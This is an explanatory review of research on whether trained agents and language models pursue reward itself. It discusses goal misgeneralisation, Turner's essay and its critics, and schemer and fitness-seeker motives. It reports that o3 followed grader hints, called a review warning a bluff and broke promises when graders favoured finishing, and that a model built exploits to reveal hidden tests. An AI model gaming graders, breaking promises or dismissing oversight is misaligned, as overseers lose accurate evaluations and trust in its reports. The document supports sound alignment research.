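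Even a preference for unexplained keys might not come from pretraining, since developers usually train language models further with rewards. Comparing the same model before and after that stage would help show where the preference came from. Brown and Young's results suggest that early associations could persist through later training, but their agents learned from reward in both stages, so the first stage is only loosely comparable to pretraining.

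### Goals and habits of movement

One could object that an agent like the one in CoinRun has no goal, only a habit of moving right. Langosco and colleagues tested this by letting the agent walk through the wall at the end of the level. In training, the coin had always been next to this wall. If the agent was trying to reach the wall, it should have stopped there or come back, but it kept going right all 114 times it reached the wall.

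The critic's value estimate was highest when the agent was just in front of the wall, and seeing a coin made no clear difference to the estimate. The critic therefore valued the wall as a cue, but the actor did not pursue it. The objection is largely right for this agent, although "move right" can't mean a fixed series of button presses, since the agent had to get past different obstacles in every level.

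Langosco and colleagues also describe a more formal test, which compares two explanations of an agent's path. The first is that the agent was seeking some goal:

*P*(path | goal-seeking) = Σ *P*(path | goal) × *P*(goal)

The sum covers every goal the agent might have, such as reaching each square of a grid. The second explanation is that the agent was following a fixed rule for what to do in each square, and its probability is a similar sum over such rules. In a small grid, the researchers constructed a path to the place where the goal used to be, and the test gave a probability above 99.9% that the agent was seeking a goal. For an agent that had memorised one route and got stuck when it started elsewhere, the probability was 7%. The test works well in a small grid, but the calculation soon becomes impractical in larger tasks, and someone has to list the possible goals in advance.

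*Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes an agent whose policy is a decision tree, which people can read directly. The agent trained with its goal always in the top right corner and lava always in the same place, and it got stuck when either moved. The paper calls this goal misgeneralisation, but that term refers to an agent that competently pursues the wrong goal. Since this agent got stuck, it seems more likely that it had learned a route. Training with random positions solved the problem.

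A simpler test is to change where the agent starts, block its usual route or move the cue. An agent that has learned a route or a direction should then fail to reach the cue, while one that pursues the cue should find another way to it. Brown and Young's agents pass much of this test, because the mazes and object positions changed in every episode. They might still have been following a rule such as "if the cross is above you, go up". Mazes in which an agent must first move away from the cross would show whether it can do more than follow such a rule.

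The agent that chased the keys on display seems to have been attracted by the sight of a key, much as pigeons peck at a light that comes before food. Its behavior seems to fall somewhere between a habit and the pursuit of a goal. It was not just repeating a route, since the mazes varied. But if its goal had been to own as many keys as possible, it would have had no reason to chase keys it already owned.

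## Whether agents come to pursue reward itself

Keys and corners came with reward in training, so an agent that wanted reward itself would have fetched the keys and opened the chests as reliably as one that wanted keys. Some researchers therefore expect capable agents to end up seeking reward, or a high grade from whatever assigns the reward. Others expect them to keep seeking the things that happened to come with it.

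If a maze contained a switch that adds 1 to an agent's score and a chest that no longer adds to the score when opened, an agent that pursues reward would go to the switch, while one that pursues opening chests would go to the chest. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably chooses reward over the task when it can have only one of them. He argues that reinforcement learning will not usually produce such an agent.

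### What reward does to a policy

Turner's argument rests on how reward enters the calculation. In REINFORCE, the simplest policy gradient method, the agent acts, and training then changes the policy's adjustable numbers θ by

Δθ = α × *G* × ∇ log π(*a* | *s*)

The last term is the direction that makes the chosen action more likely, and the return *G* only sets how far to move. For the earlier agent that picks up a key with probability 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), a return of 1 raises θ from 0 to 0.05 and the probability from 50% to about 51%. The policy's input is the maze, not the return, so the agent can learn to pick up the key without any notion of reward.

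In one of Turner's examples, a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The reward strengthens the computations the robot is running at that moment, which mostly concern rubbish and bins. If the robot later finds out about the button, it has little reason to press it, because no past reward strengthened any interest in the button. It even has a reason to avoid the button, since pressing it would strengthen pressing, and a robot that came to care about the button would put away less rubbish.

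Training selects agents that get a lot of reward, but Turner argues that it selects just as strongly for anything that always goes with reward. For example, if the goal is the only red object in every maze, training also selects for reaching red objects. Evolution selected for leaving descendants, but it did not produce people who care about that above all else.

Some learning methods provably find the policy with the highest reward, but Turner points out that the proofs assume far more exploration than real agents can do. If the proofs applied to people, anyone would cross the world to take an extremely pleasurable drug they had never tried.

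In 2023 Turner added a note limiting the essay to model-free policy gradient methods, which adjust a policy without using a model of the world to plan. A program that searches possible plans for the one with the most reward clearly pursues reward. Turner also expected agents to care somewhat about reward, as some people do, but not as their main goal.

One of Turner's arguments works less well for language models. He expected agents to learn to value other things before they knew anything about reward, as children care about their friends long before they hear of dopamine. But a language model learns a great deal about reward from text before reinforcement learning begins, so it may already have thoughts about reward that reinforcement learning can strengthen from the start. Turner has since accepted this and now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, but he still doesn't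 expect it to arise spontaneously.

### Imperfect rewards and limited exploration

Paul Christiano, replying to Turner, argued that an agent with a good understanding of the world will usually get more reward by choosing the actions it expects to be rewarded than by trying to complete the task. Training should then favour choosing actions for their expected reward, unless the reward matches the task perfectly.

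Lukas Finnveden made a similar point about agents that learn from human ratings. Suppose an agent can answer 70% of questions correctly, and raters mistakenly accept a fifth of its wrong answers. If it always tries to be right, its average reward per question is 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.76. If it instead tries to make its answers to the other 30% look convincing, and raters accept half of them, its average reward is 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85. This advantage is available on every hard question, so the agent doesn't need to find a hidden switch to get it.

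This is probably the most serious problem for Turner's conclusion, but it doesn't show that the agent will pursue approval in general. The agent might learn only to sound confident and add plausible references, which are cues that happen to please raters.

Another dispute concerned what the agent tries during training. Wei Dai imagined an agent that receives its reward as an input, becomes curious about the number and wonders whether to increase it. He argued that if answering "yes" would raise the reward, training should push the agent towards that answer. Quintin Pope replied that ordinary policy gradient methods don't anticipate rewards in this way, and have no example to learn from if the agent never tries acting on "yes". Others pointed out that an agent can still become more likely to do something it has never tried, because networks generalise from similar actions.

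### When the agent can see its reward

An answer in *When is reward ever the optimization target?*, an online discussion of Turner's essay, argues that even a model-free method can produce an agent that tracks reward. It compares two networks that choose between a left arm and a right arm, where one arm gives a reward of 1 and the other gives 0. The first network has no inputs. If the left arm gives the reward of 1 during training, the network learns to choose left. If someone then swaps the rewards, it keeps choosing left until further training slowly reverses the habit.

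The second network receives a record of its past rewards and trains in an environment where the arms sometimes swap. It learns to treat a run of zeros as evidence of a swap. After perhaps five failures it switches to the other arm, even though its connections no longer change. Both networks are trained the same way, but the second has learned a procedure for finding reward.

This is a good counterexample to the claim that model-free training can't produce such an agent. But it doesn't settle what the network pursues, because the network receives the reward as an observation, like a light or a key. If someone fed it false reward readings, it would presumably follow them even if the arm they favoured gave no reward, and the displayed reward would then be a cue that the network pursues.

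### Reward design and continued learning

Steven Byrnes, who studies how brain-like AI might work, takes a position between Turner and his critics. In the same discussion, he suggested softening the conclusion from "the agent won't try to maximize reward" to "the agent won't necessarily" do so. He thinks a person's innate rewards strongly influence what that person ends up wanting without becoming the goal.

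A small change to a reward function can completely change what an agent learns to do. If a program that learns board games gets +1 for losing and −1 for winning, the same code will make it very good at losing. The agent learns from the rewards it gets, which may differ from what the designer intended. If a designer wants to penalise lying but the penalty comes only when somebody catches the lie, training can teach the agent to avoid being caught. Byrnes thinks that nobody yet knows what reward function would make a powerful agent care about people, and that researchers give this question far too little attention.

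How an agent should protect its current goals also depends on how it learns. Suppose an agent likes raspberries but would get a larger reward for eating blueberries. If it learns from each bite, eating blueberries will make it like them. An agent that understands this and cares about raspberries should avoid blueberries, much as Byrnes avoids highly addictive drugs. If training instead compares whole policies at the end of each episode and keeps those that earned the most reward, the agent should eat the blueberries so that its policy survives, along with its liking for raspberries.

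These arguments are about agents that understand their own training. A rat pressing a lever for a light can't protect its preferences in this way, and neither could the small networks that collected keys.

### Motives that look the same in training

The behavioural selection model, which Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris proposed in 2025, sorts motives by what they aim at. When an agent's action makes its work look good, the work gets a high grade, the grade produces reward, and training strengthens whatever led to the action. The strengthened pattern then influences how the agent behaves after training, which may have consequences for years. A motive aimed at any point in this chain can lead to the same well-rewarded action.

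Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes three families of motive that training could favour:

| Family | What the agent wants | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness-seekers | To be selected by training, or something just before that in the chain | Getting a high reward on the current task |
| Schemers | Something that lasting influence would help it achieve | Behaving well in training to gain power later |
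| Kludges | A collection of things that usually lead to selection | Passing visible tests, pleasing the user and finishing quickly |

A bundle of learned cues is a makeshift substitute for pursuing reward itself, and the agent that collected keys and opened chests had a very simple one. A more capable agent might be attracted to hundreds of cues, each suited to some part of its training. Together, these attractions might earn as much reward as deliberately trying to maximise it, but they would probably work less well in unfamiliar situations.

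Since all three families can earn the same reward, reward alone can't determine which one training produces. Redwood Research suggests that a single goal that applies in every task might have an advantage, because training strengthens it each time. Schemers and fitness-seekers both have such a goal. But schemers also have to remember why they want to be selected, and this extra reasoning may fade if it never affects their behavior in training.

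Fitness-seekers can also have different goals. One might want reward on the current task, while another might want developers to deploy it, even if it has to give up some reward. The model leaves out at least one influence that could matter a great deal, which is that agents may change what they want after training by thinking about their own motives or passing ideas to one another.

### Why more tasks might favour reward-seeking

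A toy mathematical model from 2026 explores when a general habit of thinking about reward would beat separate skills for each task. In each environment, an agent reasons about how to get reward on a proportion *p* of its attempts. Its average reward is

*R* = *p* × *x* + (1 − *p*) × *y*

Here *x* is the agent's average reward when it reasons about reward, and *y*, its local skill, is its average reward when it doesn't. Training gradually changes all three numbers. A change in one environment can also carry over to other environments, to a different degree for each number.

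Suppose *p* is 0.01, *x* is 0.6 and *y* is 0.4. Reasoning about reward works better at first, but with a single environment the agent practises its local skill on 99% of its attempts. That skill soon reaches 0.6, so reasoning about reward loses its advantage before it becomes noticeably more common.

Now suppose the habit carries over completely between environments, but both kinds of skill must be learned separately in each. Training in any one environment then strengthens the habit in all the others. If the three numbers are otherwise equally easy to train, the habit takes over once there are roughly 300 environments. If the agent starts out reasoning about reward on one attempt in a thousand, that number rises to roughly 3,000. It is lower if reasoning about reward has a larger initial advantage, or if training changes the habit faster than it improves local skills.

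The author says it is unrealistic to assume that every attempt either involves reasoning about reward or doesn't, that a single number describes the agent's tendency to do so, and that the effects from different environments simply add up. The model also treats the two kinds of skill as unrelated, although an agent that reasons about reward still has to find the key. If local skill also helped reward-seeking attempts, the habit of reasoning about reward could take over more easily. But if that reasoning added nothing to local skill, training would not favour it.

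Task variety would also favour other general skills, such as arithmetic, that are not reward-seeking. The model therefore shows how variety could favour reward-seeking if reasoning about reward helps. Turner had already noted in 2022 that rewards from many different tasks might all strengthen thoughts about reward. Researchers have yet to measure the quantities in the model in a real training run.

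### Language models that reason about graders

Language models offer more direct evidence because they often write out their reasoning before they answer. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) studied OpenAI's o3 during a stage of reinforcement learning before any safety training. They use "metagaming" to mean reasoning about grading or oversight that isn't part of the task's scenario.

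As this stage went on, the model metagamed more, both in tests of its behaviour and in hard engineering tasks. In the behaviour tests, the share of cases in which it mentioned that it might be in a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. In one test that tempted it to falsify records, metagaming became more common while the length of its reasoning hardly changed, so longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase.

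Later training had mixed effects. In the records test, metagaming fell from 54.9% of cases to 2.7% in the released model, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. In another test, where the model learned that scoring too well would stop its deployment, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and misbehaviour rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. The fall in metagaming in the records test is hard to interpret, because the model may have learned to stop writing such thoughts down.

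What a model writes about reward doesn't necessarily reveal its motive either. The phrase "to get a higher reward" may just mean "to do well", and the model could have learned it from text about AI. A better test is whether the model behaves differently when there are signs that its work will be graded.

*A Toy Environment for Exploring Reasoning about Reward* describes such a test. The prompt asks the model for an odd or an even number, while a separate field hints that the other kind will earn reward. A copy of o3 from late in reinforcement learning followed the hint more often than an early copy or the released model. Changing the field's name made little difference, so the model wasn't simply reacting to the word "reward". It still followed the hint when the researchers wrote it in an extremely obscure programming language. It sometimes followed the hint even after they told it that doing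 so would be misaligned, or that people would review its reasoning. In some cases it decided that the threat of review was a bluff.

One commenter on these results argued that only a model that mainly wanted reward on the current task would misbehave so openly, since a schemer would hide it. The researcher replied that the model had little reason to hide anything, because it had not yet had any safety training and often persuaded itself that nobody would catch it or that the developers wanted it to follow the hint. The researcher's conclusion about the model's motive was "we can't tell what it is", which seems right on this evidence.

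### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A hint in the prompt may also lead the model to recognise that it is being tested and do what it thinks the testers want. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) avoided this by changing what models believed before the test. They wrote thousands of documents, such as articles and internal memos, that described what a grader rewards, and trained models to predict the text.

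Their documents also gave someone else the opposite preference. If a model learned only that the grader liked a certain coding style, it might adopt that style because it assumed that users liked it too. Højmark and colleagues therefore trained two copies of each model. In one experiment, the first copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The second learned the reverse. Their measure is

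Gap = rate of a behaviour when the grader favours it − rate when the other party favours it

The researchers then gave the models a coding task that required them to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool. The models could finish the task only by breaking that promise.

| Copy of o3 | Broke the promise if grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise if grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
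| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Before reading any of the documents, the late copy broke the promise about as often as it did when it believed that the grader rewards finishing. Learning that the grader rewards honesty changed its behaviour, so its honesty in that condition is weak evidence that it cares about honesty.

The same pattern appeared with matters of style, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the late copy sided with the grader more than the early copy did, whether the grader's preference conflicted with that of users, OpenAI's leadership or European law. The increase was clear in some tests and small or uncertain in others. When two of these other parties disagreed, the results changed much less over training. This suggests that training made the model more responsive to the grader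 in particular.

Højmark and colleagues checked the method on three versions of another OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b, which they had trained to please graders, users or OpenAI's leadership. The method usually identified the right party, but the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four tests. The original model already favoured the grader, and the training may not have fully reversed this.

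They also tested models trained to cheat for reward (reward hacking). On one choice of coding style, the average gap in favour of the grader was 33 points for ordinary gpt-oss-120b and 86 points for the version trained to cheat. For another model, Kimi K2.5, the gap rose from 2 points to 15. Learning to cheat in particular tasks apparently made both models give graders more weight outside those tasks.

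In 2025, Anthropic researchers found that training on reward hacking can increase other kinds of misbehaviour in unfamiliar situations. One remedy is to say in the training prompt that cheating is allowed, so that the model doesn't learn to cheat against instructions. Højmark and colleagues call this only a partial solution. But frequent reasoning about graders doesn't always come with broader misbehaviour. Schoen and Nitishinskaya gave o3 some of Anthropic's tests and found no misaligned answers.

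Models sometimes target the grading process directly. Højmark and colleagues cite a pre-release evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. In it, the model built exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a task's hidden tests.

### Telling a grade from a reward

A model that follows signs of grading might be pursuing the signs themselves, the grader's approval, or the reward that training uses to change it.

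The number test shows whether a model is following a sign of grading or following instructions. But a model drawn to the hint and a model seeking reward would both follow the hint, because it was supposed to show what would earn reward. Changing the field's name rules out only an attraction to one word.

The promise experiment goes further, because the late copy of o3 responded to a belief about the grader that it had learned elsewhere. An attraction to visible signs of grading can't explain this, since both copies saw the same task. But the experiment can't separate approval from reward, because the documents described them as going together. Højmark and colleagues also say that their measure doesn't distinguish a model that seeks approval for its own sake from one that seeks it to avoid being changed.

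Anthropic researchers tried to lead a version of Claude step by step towards rewriting its own reward function, and the model rewrote it in far fewer than 1% of trials. The low rate fits Turner's prediction, but the model was much less capable than those of 2026. It may also have failed to notice the opportunity or expected someone to object.

Redwood Research proposes an "honest test", in which developers truthfully offer a model control over its own training on an isolated computer. A model that wants reward on the current task should set its reward to the maximum. One that wants developers to keep using it should decline, because accepting would reveal its misalignment. Getting the model to believe the offer is difficult. The late copy of o3 would be a poor candidate, since it had dismissed a plain warning about human review as a bluff.

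A devaluation test, like the one in which rats worked for a cue after the sugar had made them sick, could show whether a model pursues a grading cue or reward itself. Researchers could use Højmark and colleagues' method to teach a model that developers discard the scores in a certain field without using them in training. They would first need to check that the model treated this as true and could apply it to the task. A model that pursued reward should then ignore the field. If the model still followed the field more often than an equally prominent one unrelated to grading, it would be pursuing the score itself as a cue.
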